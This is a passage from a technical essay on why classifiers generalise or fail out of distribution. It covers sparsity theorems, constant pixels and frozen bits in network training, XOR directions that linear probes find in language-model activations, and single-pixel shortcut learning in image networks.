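where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is a binomial coefficient. The price of searching has gone up from k log n to kn. With k = 3 and n = 10,000 that is a change from about 28 to 30,000. The growth with n is unavoidable, since even the rules that compare one weighted sum with a threshold have VC dimension n + 1.

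Counting directions instead of features has another drawback. Suppose the corner pixel y is red in every training image, with red coded as 0 and blue as 1, and the intended concept is "dog if w·x > 0", where w gives the corner no weight. The rule "dog if w·x + 100y > 0" fits the training data equally well because y is always 0 there. This rule uses one more feature than the intended concept but the same number of directions, since each uses a single weighted sum. Yet when the corner is blue, it classifies practically every animal as a dog. A measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates can't penalize a rule for using one extra pixel.

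Something else would have to break the tie, and the margin might do so. The margin is the distance between the nearest training examples and the boundary where the answer changes. A rule that maximises it puts no weight on a pixel that was 0 in every example, because that weight would make the weight vector w longer without helping to separate the examples. Aaronson asked in his talk whether sparsity or a maximum-margin principle could explain successful OOD generalisation. The paper answers this question for sparsity and lists the margin among its open problems.

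### What the census experiment adds

The experiment on incomes in California and Texas is the paper's only empirical test. The classifier was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Aaronson and colleagues tried 17 penalty strengths with five random splits each. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features normally used to predict income.

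| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Using too few columns lowered scores in both states. Choosing the model with the best Californian score would have meant using about 449 columns and losing only 0.6 points in Texas against the best choice. The steep losses come at the end of the range, where the classifier gained only about one column between the last two rows but lost 1.7 points. The penalty was twenty times weaker in the last row, and a weaker penalty allows larger weights as well as more of them. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using few columns from that of keeping weights small.

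It doesn't check the theorem's main condition either. The researchers measured how much each column's distribution differed between the two states and found that the largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns. But the condition is about joint distributions, and it includes the features of the true rule, which nobody knows. The same measurement would show no shift in the perfect-cue example, where each feature's own distribution stays the same. The researchers describe their result as an association between sparsity and OOD performance.

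### "Cat" is not sparse in pixels

No three pixels determine whether a photograph shows a cat. The cat can be anywhere in the frame, and a sparse rule must use the same pixels for every picture, so a rule that finds cats wherever they appear needs nearly all the pixels. Arbitrary rules on many pixels are impractical to learn. For all yes-or-no rules on three of 10,000 pixels, the bound is 3,600 examples, but it rises to 73 million for 20 pixels and 74 billion for 30.

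Allowing only some of the rules on k pixels can reduce the required sample size. The matching condition is harder to relax. If the intended concept uses thousands of pixels, those pixels must have the same joint distribution in both sources, and a change of lighting is enough to violate that. In photographs where the cat's ear reaches into the top-left corner, even the corner pixel belongs to the intended concept. The remaining guarantee protects only against changes in pixels that no sensible rule would use. It covers the constant pixel, provided the animal stays out of the corner, but not a new camera or background.

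The paper's premise is that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. If the list had good enough features, such as ears and snouts, "cat or dog" might depend on only a few of them. But a network has to compute such features from pixels, and it usually learns how to do so from training data. If the corner was red in all of that data, a learned "snout detector" could itself depend on the corner. The theorem takes the list of features as given, so the detector would count as one feature even if it depended on the corner.

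### Who chooses the features?

The re-description argument showed that the sparsest rule changes when the basic features change. The theorem has the same problem, because its sample bound depends on how many rules the class contains and not on which ones they are. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a numerical example. It uses the numbers 0 to 18, starting again at 0 after 18, and an unknown function that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The guess f(x) = x fits these observations and belongs to the class of all functions a·x + b. The guess f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them and belongs to the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + a·x + b. The first guess sends 0 to 0, while the second sends it to 9. Each class has 361 members, so learning theory's preference for small classes gives no reason to choose one guess over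 the other.

Philosophers have tried to find a list of basic features that isn't arbitrary. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, starts from direct measurements, each of which gives a value with one unbroken range of error. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone first examines a green emerald so close to Goodman's time t that the clock can't show whether it was before or after, the result in ordinary terms is "green, at about t". In the other vocabulary it is "either grue or bleen", which is two separate ranges. An instrument that measured grue directly would have to be less precise or detect some new physical quantity, and a theory that assumes a new quantity is longer. Scorzato therefore compares theories by the length of their shortest formulation, counting only formulations that keep the same measurements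 at the same precision.

For a camera, this standard favours pixel colours as the basic features, so "cat XOR pixel colour" needs one more feature than "cat or dog". That seems a fair answer to Goodman. The standard doesn't help with the perfect cue, since the corner pixel is as measurable as any other. The previous objection also applies, because "cat" is not sparse in the features that a camera measures.

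Any preference among hypotheses can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions in a suitable language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore propose replacing absolute simplicity with how accessible a rule is from the information a learner already has. "Text of *Hamlet*" is a short description of the play for anyone who has a copy. Similarly, a rule for recognising cats may use thousands of pixels and still be short for a program that can download an existing image model. Ebtekar and colleagues define an ideal predictor that weights programs by their length, given access to all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the ideal one lacked.

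This deals with the pixel problem better than sparsity does, but the ideal predictor cannot be computed, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider the evidence that neural networks approximate it to be preliminary. Their theorem also concerns a predictor that is told the right answer after each guess. With a perfect cue, "report the colour of the corner" is a very short program, so such a predictor would probably start with the shortcut and abandon it after some mistakes. A classifier in use often gets no corrections, so it would keep making them.

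*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the measure of simplicity open. It assumes that the measure is fixed in advance and that the true model is the simplest one consistent with the training data. It then derives how many examples a learner needs if it rewards both simplicity and fit. In one of the paper's two settings, the true model is simpler than every false alternative by a fixed gap. In the other, there is no such gap, but models almost as simple as the true one must make similar predictions. If we count features, the constant pixel example resembles the first setting, because the XOR rule uses one more feature than the true rule. The perfect cue example violates the paper's basic assumption, because a false alternative is the simplest model consistent with the training data.

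### Finding the sparse rule

The theorem guarantees that a sparse rule which fits will do well, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. A computer could try all 1.67 × 10^11 combinations of three features out of 10,000, but there are about 2.7 × 10^33 combinations of ten, which is far too many to try. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that for many classes of yes-or-no rules, finding the smallest one that fits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

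The 1987 paper "Occam's Razor" avoids this difficulty by not requiring the learner to find the simplest rule. If training and test pictures come from the same source, the learner then just needs somewhat more examples, because it chooses from a somewhat larger class of rules. But the learner can fail completely if the source changes, because a rule with one feature more than necessary may be "cat XOR pixel colour".

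In practice, people use substitutes such as the L1 penalty, which is fast (the whole census experiment took about half an hour on a laptop) but doesn't always find the sparsest rule. According to Aaronson and colleagues, finding explicit algorithms to recover the relevant directions is an open problem.

### Trained networks need not be sparse

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly limit the number of features a network uses. Unless something sets the corner pixel's weights to zero, the network's output depends on that pixel at least slightly, and the same is true of every other pixel. Read strictly, the theorem then gives no useful guarantee, because A contains every pixel and D′ has to match D everywhere.

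The theorem can also be used for a network that only approximately follows a k-sparse rule. If the network gives the same answer as some k-sparse rule on all but a share η of the later pictures, and the theorem applies to that rule, then the network's error is at most ε + η. A tiny dependence on the corner therefore does little harm if it almost never changes the answer. But a low training error doesn't guarantee that η is small, because η depends on pictures that never occur in training. Whether it is small for a real network has to be tested by experiment.

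## What does a trained network do with a pixel that never varied?

An ordinary network usually ends training with a small, haphazard dependence on a pixel that never varied, far too weak to produce the rule "cat XOR pixel colour". The evidence comes from the arithmetic of training, which anyone can check by hand, and from experiments on short strings of bits. Language models are a harder case because some of them already contain XORs of unrelated features.

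### The weights of a constant pixel

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm works out how the loss would change if a given weight grew slightly (this is the weight's gradient), then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A neuron in a fully connected first layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the pixel values, the w's are weights, and b is the bias, a number added whatever the picture. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight wᵢ is the gradient for z times xᵢ. The gradient for b is just the gradient for z.

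If pixel i is 0 in every training picture, the gradient for wᵢ is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) makes the same point for any set of unused inputs when training without regularisation. The usual exception is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, an unused weight falls to 37% of its starting value after 100,000 steps.

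If the pixel has some other constant value c, the gradient for wᵢ is c times the gradient for the bias, so the weight changes in proportion to the bias and the two act as a single bias. A picture stores each pixel as three numbers, and both cases occur in a pixel that is always red. Its red value is 1 throughout training, so the red weights change along with the biases, while its blue value is 0, so the blue weights keep their random initial values. When the corner pixel turns from red to blue, each neuron's input loses the red weight, which changed during training, and gains the blue weight, which is still random.

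The network's response therefore depends on preprocessing. Subtracting each input's training average turns a constant pixel into 0. Standardisation also divides by the input's standard deviation, which is risky here because that deviation is zero. If the software adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, a later change in the pixel's colour becomes an enormous input.

### How far can one pixel move the network?

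A 224 by 224 pixel photograph with three colour channels has 150,528 inputs. A common scheme draws the starting weights with variance 2/150,528, so a typical weight is about 0.004 in size. Switching one unused input from 0 to 1 typically changes a neuron's sum by that amount. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the sum has variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the change is about a quarter of one percent of the standard deviation.

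Such a nudge can change the answer for a picture already close to the boundary between cat and dog. But the XOR rule requires the same change of colour to flip every answer, from cat to dog or from dog to cat. A linear classifier cannot do this, because changing the pixel shifts every picture's score by the same amount in the same direction. A deeper network could, but only if it had neurons whose response to the animal reversed with the pixel, and nothing in training encourages such neurons to form.

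This argument covers only one pixel, and it makes the conclusion plausible without proving it, since later layers can amplify small changes. Suppose an eight-pixel border was black in every training photo, leaving 20,736 inputs unused. If they all switch from 0 to 1, the effects of their random weights partly cancel, but a typical neuron still moves by about 0.5, more than a third of its spread. Someone who chose the sign of each change to suit one neuron could move it by about 60. This makes unused directions a natural place to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to change a network's answer.

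A pixel that is constant at a value other than 0 can also matter more. If a neuron's bias moved by 0.1 in training and the pixel was coded 1, the pixel's weight also moved by 0.1, about 27 times its typical starting size. The change still adds the same offset to that neuron for every picture.

The argument changes for a convolutional network, which uses the same filters everywhere. No weight belongs to the corner alone, and the filters get their gradients from everything else in the picture. With 7 by 7 pixel filters that move two pixels at a time, as in the ResNet-50 models described earlier, the corner pixel falls inside only 4 of each filter's 12,544 positions. It counts for more there, because a filter has 147 inputs instead of 150,528, and one of them changes the result by about 0.12 at the start of training.

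The network will then respond to a blue dot in the corner much as it responds to one elsewhere, and if blue dots occurred elsewhere in the training images, training has shaped that response. To follow the XOR rule, the network would also have to detect that the dot is in the corner. It has some information about position, because the blank padding around the image makes the edges look different, but it can fit the training data without combining position, colour and animal in this way.

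### Experiments with one frozen bit

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, tested the constant-pixel case on strings of bits, each +1 or −1. During training they held one bit at +1 and drew the others at random; in testing they drew all the bits at random. They call this setup the canonical holdout.

Let x be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let y be +1 for a red corner pixel and −1 for a blue one. XOR is multiplication in this coding, so "cat or dog" is x and "cat XOR pixel colour" is x·y. The two are equal whenever the corner is red.

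The Boolean influence of a bit on a rule is the probability, over random inputs, that flipping the bit changes the rule's answer. The corner pixel has influence 0 on "cat or dog", as long as the animal stays out of the corner, and influence 1 on "cat XOR pixel colour". In a majority vote among three bits, each bit has influence ½ because flipping it changes the result only when the other two disagree.

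If the network learns the true rule with the frozen bit fixed at +1, then half its mean squared error on the test inputs equals the bit's influence. For the XOR rule, the network learns x, which is wrong by 2 on every picture whose corner pixel changed to blue. These pictures are half of the test inputs, so the mean squared error is 2 and the bit's influence is 1.

The main experiment used strings of 11 bits. The first three bits pointed to one of the other eight, and the label was the majority vote of the three bits starting there. Abbe and colleagues froze each of the last eight bits in turn and trained every network 40 times. The error was close to the frozen bit's influence for a fully connected network with four hidden layers and for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The MLP-Mixer followed the same trend with a higher error. When the sixth bit was frozen,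 the MLP-Mixer split the rule's constant term about equally between a true constant and the frozen bit.

The researchers prove this even split for linear regression, and it follows from the gradients above. The bias and the weight of a bit frozen at +1 get the same gradient, so if both start near 0, they end up equal. Suppose a classifier needs a constant of 0.4 in its score. Gradient descent gives 0.2 to the bias and 0.2 to the frozen bit's weight, so when the bit flips to −1, the two cancel and the constant disappears. A linear classifier can therefore come to rely on a constant pixel, but only for its offset.

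Depth reduces this effect. In linear networks with more layers or smaller starting weights, the error moved towards the influence, so the frozen bit contributed less. The last layer's bias feeds directly into the output and learns the constant early, while the signals to earlier layers are still weak.

### The lowest-degree rule

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) uses polynomials to explain why a network would leave the frozen bit out. Any function of ±1 bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different bits. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The function's degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one product, which is 3 here.

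Now let the true rule be x₁·x₂, with x₂ fixed at 1 in training. Adding (1 − x₂) times anything to a rule that fits gives another rule that fits, because 1 − x₂ is 0 on all the training data. So the rules that fit include x₁x₂, which has degree 2, and both x₁ and x₁ + c(1 − x₂) for any number c, which have degree 1. To break ties in degree, the researchers compare the sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next degree down, and so on. Exactly one rule always comes out lowest, and here it is x₁.

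The argument about sparse rules also applies to "cat or dog", however complicated that rule is in pixels. Replacing the constant pixel with its training value shortens every product that contained it, so the lowest-degree rule never uses the pixel.

Abbe and colleagues prove that training finds this rule, or comes close to it, for some simple networks. One is the random features model, a layer of many neurons with fixed random weights in which only the output weights are trained. With d inputs, each input moves a neuron by roughly 1/√d, as in the calculation for the photograph, and a product of two inputs contributes only about 1/d to the neuron's output. Building a degree-k product from these neurons requires output weights whose squared length is at least of order dᵏ. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₁x₂. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest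 output weights that fit, so it learns x₁. The proof requires a suitable activation function and a rule that depends on only a few of many inputs. It fails for neurons that square their input, because products of one and two bits then need output weights of similar length, and the preference for x₁ is weaker for ReLU neurons.

They also prove the result for two kinds of linear network with small starting weights. In experiments, a transformer trained on 15-bit inputs also learned rules very close to the lowest-degree ones. In one test, the true rule was x₀·x₁ and the training data left out the case in which both bits are −1. The lowest-degree rule that fits that data is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing case instead of the correct +1. Pictures are not strings of bits, but a follow-up, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions* (2024), proves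 a similar result for random features models with non-binary inputs.

Preferring low degree is different from preferring sparsity, since a sum of a hundred bits has degree 1 but uses a hundred features. If two bits are always equal in training and the true rule is their sum, the sparsest rule is twice one of them. The lowest-degree rule keeps both, because two coefficients of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one coefficient of 2. For a constant pixel, both preferences lead to the same rule.

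### Where the preference weakens

When the true rule is a product of two bits and one of them stays at 1, a network that splits the difference learns

(1 − α)·x₁ + α·x₁x₂,

where α is the leakage. Once x₂ turns to −1 the output is (1 − 2α)·x₁. With α = 0 the network ignores the frozen bit, with α = 1 it follows the XOR rule, and at α = ½ it has no answer at all. A network that leaks a little still gives the right sign.

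In the 2023 experiments, some transformers with a causal mask leaked heavily. The mask, also used in language models that write text one word at a time, limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The table shows five of the eight placements tried on strings of 16 bits, each averaged over ten runs. Positional embeddings are numbers that encode each bit's position in the string. The second column in each pair is 1 − 2α, so 1 means the network ignores the fixed bit and −1 would mean it follows the XOR rule.

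| Bits multiplied | Bit fixed in training | α, no positional embeddings | Output after the flip | α, with positional embeddings | Output after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

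In two placements, the network without positional embeddings had α near ½, so its output barely favored either answer on inputs with the bit flipped. Even in those cases, it did not learn the XOR rule. With positional embeddings, the worst leakage was 0.17.

The preference also weakens when there are very few irrelevant inputs. On a product of four bits with one frozen, a transformer that received only those four bits almost recovered the full product, but this effect shrank quickly as the number of irrelevant bits grew. A photograph has many irrelevant inputs. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers also leaked somewhat, as did two-layer networks in the mean-field parameterisation, and large learning rates could make the leakage worse.

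All of these tests are small. Abbe and colleagues listed images of digits as future work in 2022, and the results for transformers have been observed but not proved. The tests are still consistent with the arithmetic for photographs, and the transformer that came close to the XOR rule had no irrelevant inputs.

### The same network, whichever concept was true

None of this shows that the network learned which rule the designers wanted. "Cat or dog" and "cat XOR pixel colour" give the same training labels, so with the same random seed they produce the same weights. That network is right on blue-cornered pictures if the designers wanted "cat or dog", but wrong on every one if they wanted the XOR rule.

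Boolean influence therefore measures how much the true rule depends on the frozen bit, and the network contributes only its tendency to leave that bit out. This tendency is useful for classifying pets, but Abbe and colleagues treat it as an obstacle because they are concerned with logic and arithmetic, where the intended rule often multiplies many bits. For instance, a network trained on parity using strings with few −1s learns a lower-degree substitute and fails on strings with many.

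### XORs inside language models

A network that receives pixels has to compute the XOR itself. As with "grue", the XOR would be no harder to learn than "cat or dog" if it were already supplied as a feature. Something like this may happen when researchers train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations.

Such a classifier is a linear probe. A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in every layer. A probe multiplies the activations at one place by its own weights, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the standard use, in which researchers feed the model statements labelled true or false, train the probe to separate them, and then apply it to new statements in the hope of finding out which ones the model represents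 as true.

Suppose the activations have one direction for a feature a and another for a feature b. A linear probe can then also detect "a and b" or "a or b" by adding the two and moving the threshold, but it cannot detect a XOR b, which is true when exactly one of them is present. If the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, XOR puts opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line separates the classes. If the combinations are equally common, the probe's best accuracy is 75%, which it can reach by answering "a or b", since that matches XOR in three of the four cases. It can score higher only if the activations have a third direction that helps separate the classes.

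In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) concluded that language models do have such a direction for unrelated features. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that they might, in a discussion of a method for finding truth directions without labels. Marks thought the idea absurd and ran the experiment to disprove it.

He used the model LLaMA-2-13B and about 3,000 statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated with "not". He began half the statements with the name Alice and the rest with Bob. Then he trained probes on the 5,120 activations at the final full stop in layer 14, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The model has no obvious use for "begins with Alice XOR contains 'not'", yet a probe predicted it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The held-out test is essential because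 a probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any labelling of 2,400 statements.

Marks ran two checks that make the result harder to dismiss. First, he subtracted the average activation separately for negated and plain statements, so that probes could no longer detect whether a statement contained "not". A probe could still detect the XOR. Second, he shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps its general statistics. Probes could still distinguish Alice from Bob, but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%.

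On the shuffled model, some probes for truth scored well below 50%, which should not happen on a yes-or-no question. When commenters asked why, Marks traced it to how a small dataset was split. If the true statements about India land mostly in the training set, the false ones land mostly in the test set, and a probe that learns to treat "India" as a sign of truth does worse than chance. He repeated the experiment with 10,000 pieces of random text, each ending in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", to check that the below-chance scores disappeared with more data.

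### Why a probe cannot tell a from a ⊕ b

A probe for "true statement" might be trained only on statements about geography. Here a is whether the statement is true, and b is whether its subject is something other than geography. Like the constant pixel, b is 0 in every training example, so a and a ⊕ b have the same value in all of them.

Write A and B for the two features, coded so that each is ±1 and B is +1 throughout training. Suppose the activations contain A along one direction with strength s, and the product AB along a perpendicular direction with strength t. In training AB equals A, so both directions separate true from false, and a probe that looks for the widest separation uses both in proportion to their strengths. On a new statement its output is

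s²·A + t²·AB.

When B turns to −1, the output becomes (s² − t²)·A. If the two directions are equally strong, the output is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. If the plain feature is twice as strong, s² − t² is three fifths of s² + t², so the probe is still right but tolerates less noise. Dividing by s² + t² gives the formula for leaky networks, with α = t²/(s² + t²).

Probes often still work when a feature changes between training and use. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on the Alice statements worked well on the Bob statements. Marks reasoned that if models contained XORs of all their features at equal strength, any such change would ruin a probe, however irrelevant the feature.

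The relative strength of the features seems to explain this. When Marks looked for the directions along which the activations varied most, "contains 'not'" was the first and "Alice or Bob" the third, while their XOR became visible only after the sixth. A weak XOR reduces a probe's margin but changes few of its answers.

For negation, however, the XOR is strong, perhaps because it helps a model work out what a negated sentence asserts. Marks's truth probes carried over poorly from plain statements to negated ones, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) explains why. It reports two truth directions in several families of language models. One points from false to true for all statements. The other points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones, so it is "true XOR negated". A probe trained only on plain statements uses a mixture of the two and fails on negated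 ones. Training on both kinds of statement lets it separate the two directions.

Marks and Shah disagreed about whether this is a new kind of failure. Marks thought it was, because b is unrelated to a and does not vary, so nobody preparing the data would think of balancing it. Shah answered that it is an ordinary spurious correlation between a and a ⊕ b. Both descriptions are accurate, but Marks has the stronger practical point, because people can list the simple features that might mislead a probe but not all the XORs.

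### Where do the XORs come from?

One explanation is that the XOR directions are useful. Any yes-or-no function of a and b is a weighted sum of a constant, A, B and AB, so a model with all three directions can compute whichever function is needed later. The writer Gwern compared this to computing many things before it is clear which will matter, then discarding most of them. The difficulty is that N features give about 2ᴺ combinations to XOR together, more than a million for N = 20. Shah replied that XORs of more than two features probably become rare quickly as the number of features combined grows.

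Another explanation is that XORs are by-products. A commenter called Hoagy suggested that a model computes a slightly differently when b is present, because the two computations share parts of the network. This is enough to create an XOR direction. If the activations hold A·u when B is +1 and A·u′ when B is −1, then they hold

A·(u + u′)/2 + AB·(u − u′)/2,

and the second term is the XOR, with a strength that depends on how far u and u′ differ. On this account XORs are normally weak, as Marks observed. Fabien Roger, another commenter, tested whether random networks produce them, and found that they do so only when the input contains many copies of each feature. Marks himself leaned towards a related idea, that a probe adds up faint signals from many features that each have something to do with a combination of a and b, though he found it surprising that such a sum could be nearly perfect.

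Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, worked out a case in which the by-product explanation holds exactly. A network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons receives 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them on at a time, and has to report for every pair whether both are on. It learns to give each input one of two weights at each neuron, around 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂ the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to which weight each input has. Leaving out the noise from other inputs, and with a bias of 0.05, they respond like this:

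| v₁ | v₂ | A: 0.1 and 0.1 | B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network's task is to compute "v₁ and v₂", which equals 4(A + C − B1 − B2). Because the four columns are independent, a probe can also read any other function of the two inputs. For example, 2A + 8·B1 + 8·B2 − 8C − 0.5 equals v₁ ⊕ v₂, which the network was not trained to compute.

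The same numbers suggest why a probe can still work despite such a direction. Reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a plain feature (about twice as large in this table, if the classes are equally big), and ordinary probe training penalises large weights. If we train a probe for v₁ while v₂ is always 0, the smallest weights that work give 4A + 4·B1 − 2·B2 − 2C − 0.2, which is 0 when v₁ is off and 1 when it is on. If we then switch v₂ on, the output becomes 0.1 when v₁ is off and 0.8 when it is on. With a threshold of one half, the probe is still right in both cases, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7.

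### How general is the finding?

The evidence that models represent XORs of arbitrary features is weaker than the title of Marks's post suggests. A commenter who tried the experiment on a different model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in place of negation, read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, the accuracy that predicting "a or b" would give. Others tested Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, and beat 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns more generally that evidence of a direction for one feature does not show that a model has one for another. Some features, such as the days of the week, have no single direction, and language models arrange the days in a circle.

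A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists other sources of high accuracy, including the probe's own capacity and information already present in the input, and recommends controls with shuffled labels and untrained networks. Marks's shuffled weights serve much the same purpose as an untrained network. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a concept being readable from the activations and the model's output depending on it. They test for dependence by changing the activations and observing the output. Marks's experiments support only the claim that "Alice XOR not" can be read from the activations. That direction can still cause a probe to make errors, even if the model never uses it.

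## What happens when a single pixel or another small cue predicts the label?

When one pixel predicts the label in the training data, an image network can learn to classify by that pixel and learn almost nothing about the objects in the pictures. Gradient descent can use the pixel's colour to separate the classes, so the reassuring calculation for the constant pixel doesn't apply.

### One pixel per picture

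Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, horse and truck. They enlarged each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of its 50,176 pixels, a change people can barely see. The new pixel's position and colour varied around an average that depended on the class. They then trained two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

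On new photographs with the pixel for their class, both networks were nearly always correct. Without the pixel, their accuracy fell close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. When the photographs had another class's pixel, accuracy was 10% or lower. Accuracy below 10% is the strongest evidence that a network follows the pixel, because ignoring it would not make the network do worse than guessing.

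Learning the intended concept first did not stop the network from relying on the pixel. In another experiment, the researchers trained VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs until it scored nearly 90%, then continued training with the pixel added. Afterwards it scored 0% on photographs with another class's pixel and close to 10% on ordinary photographs, which it had previously classified well. Its original rule would presumably still have classified about 90% of the photographs correctly during the continued training, but the pixel predicted the label every time.

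The researchers also tried adding the pixel to only three of the ten classes. VGG-16 recognised the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on the three fell below 10% when the pixel was missing. They interpret this as a failure to apply what the network had learned about shapes to the three classes. A simpler possible explanation is that the network used the pixel's absence as a cue, since training pictures without a special pixel always belonged to one of the seven unaltered classes. It would then misclassify pictures from the other three when the pixel was missing.

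Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, added a similar cue on purpose, so that people could publish photographs that others could look at but not usefully train on. For each class, their program tries eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each fully on or off) at every position in a 32 by 32 picture. It picks the combination of colour and position that changes the pictures of that class most strongly and consistently, then applies it to all of them. The search takes about 30 seconds and needs no neural network.

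Every network trained on the altered pictures soon classified nearly all of them correctly. The table gives the networks' accuracy on test pictures without the added pixel.

| Pictures | Network | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained with the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (guessing gives 10%) | LeNet-5 | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 12.8% |
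| CIFAR-10 | CCT, a compact vision transformer | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| 100 ImageNet classes (guessing gives 1%) | ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 9.7% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | DenseNet-121 | 75.1% | 11.5% |

Accuracy showed no clear trend with network size, staying between 15% and 22% across WideResNets with 0.37 million to 146 million weights. The pictures were still recognizable with the pixel changed, since a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary pictures classified 99.5% of the altered ones correctly.

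Wu and colleagues tested what the network had learned by transplanting the changes onto other pictures. The ResNet-18 trained with the pixel then gave the label that matched the transplanted change 72% of the time. That figure probably understates how closely the network followed the pixel, because the transplant was inexact: they moved the difference in colour, not the colour itself.

Not every pixel works this well. When Wu and colleagues chose a position and colour for each class at random, ResNet-18 still averaged 51% on ordinary pictures over ten runs, though the runs varied widely. With the best position for each class but random colours, it scored 46%. With a fixed colour for each class but changing positions, it scored 85%, so colour alone did little damage. One likely reason is that ordinary photographs already contain many black or white pixels, so colour without position is an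 unreliable cue. The importance of position is more surprising, because Geirhos and colleagues had argued that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut in their stars and moons. These networks evidently get enough information about position to use it, perhaps from the padding at the edges.

### When the cue is missing or wrong

A cue can be imperfect because it is sometimes absent or sometimes misleading. Malhotra and colleagues tested the first case by leaving the pixel out of some training pictures. When 90% of the training pictures had the pixel, VGG-16 scored around 70% on ordinary photographs, compared with around 90% after training without any added pixels. Even when only 70% had it, the network still scored lower than it did after training without added pixels.

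This is a milder problem than the 95% cue in the cat-and-dog example, where the pixel is always present but wrong in one picture out of twenty. Here the pixel is missing from some pictures but never contradicts the label, so the network can follow it wherever it appears and learn shapes from the remaining pictures, about 5,000 instead of 50,000. Learning from so much less data could explain much of the lost accuracy.

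Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested a misleading cue using examples that were lists of 50 numbers. One number was a simple feature, usually positive for one class and negative for the other. It was uninformative in 10% of the examples, so a rule using only this number was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along it, so a rule using it needed six cut-off points instead of one.

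Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers classified 98% to 99.9% of the training examples correctly but only about 94% to 95% of new ones, which is the accuracy of the simple feature alone. When the researchers scrambled this feature among the test examples, accuracy fell to 50%. The networks could have learned the other features, since they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple one from the data. Instead, they relied on the simple feature and memorised most of its exceptions, as the large models of Sagawa and colleagues did with their minority groups.

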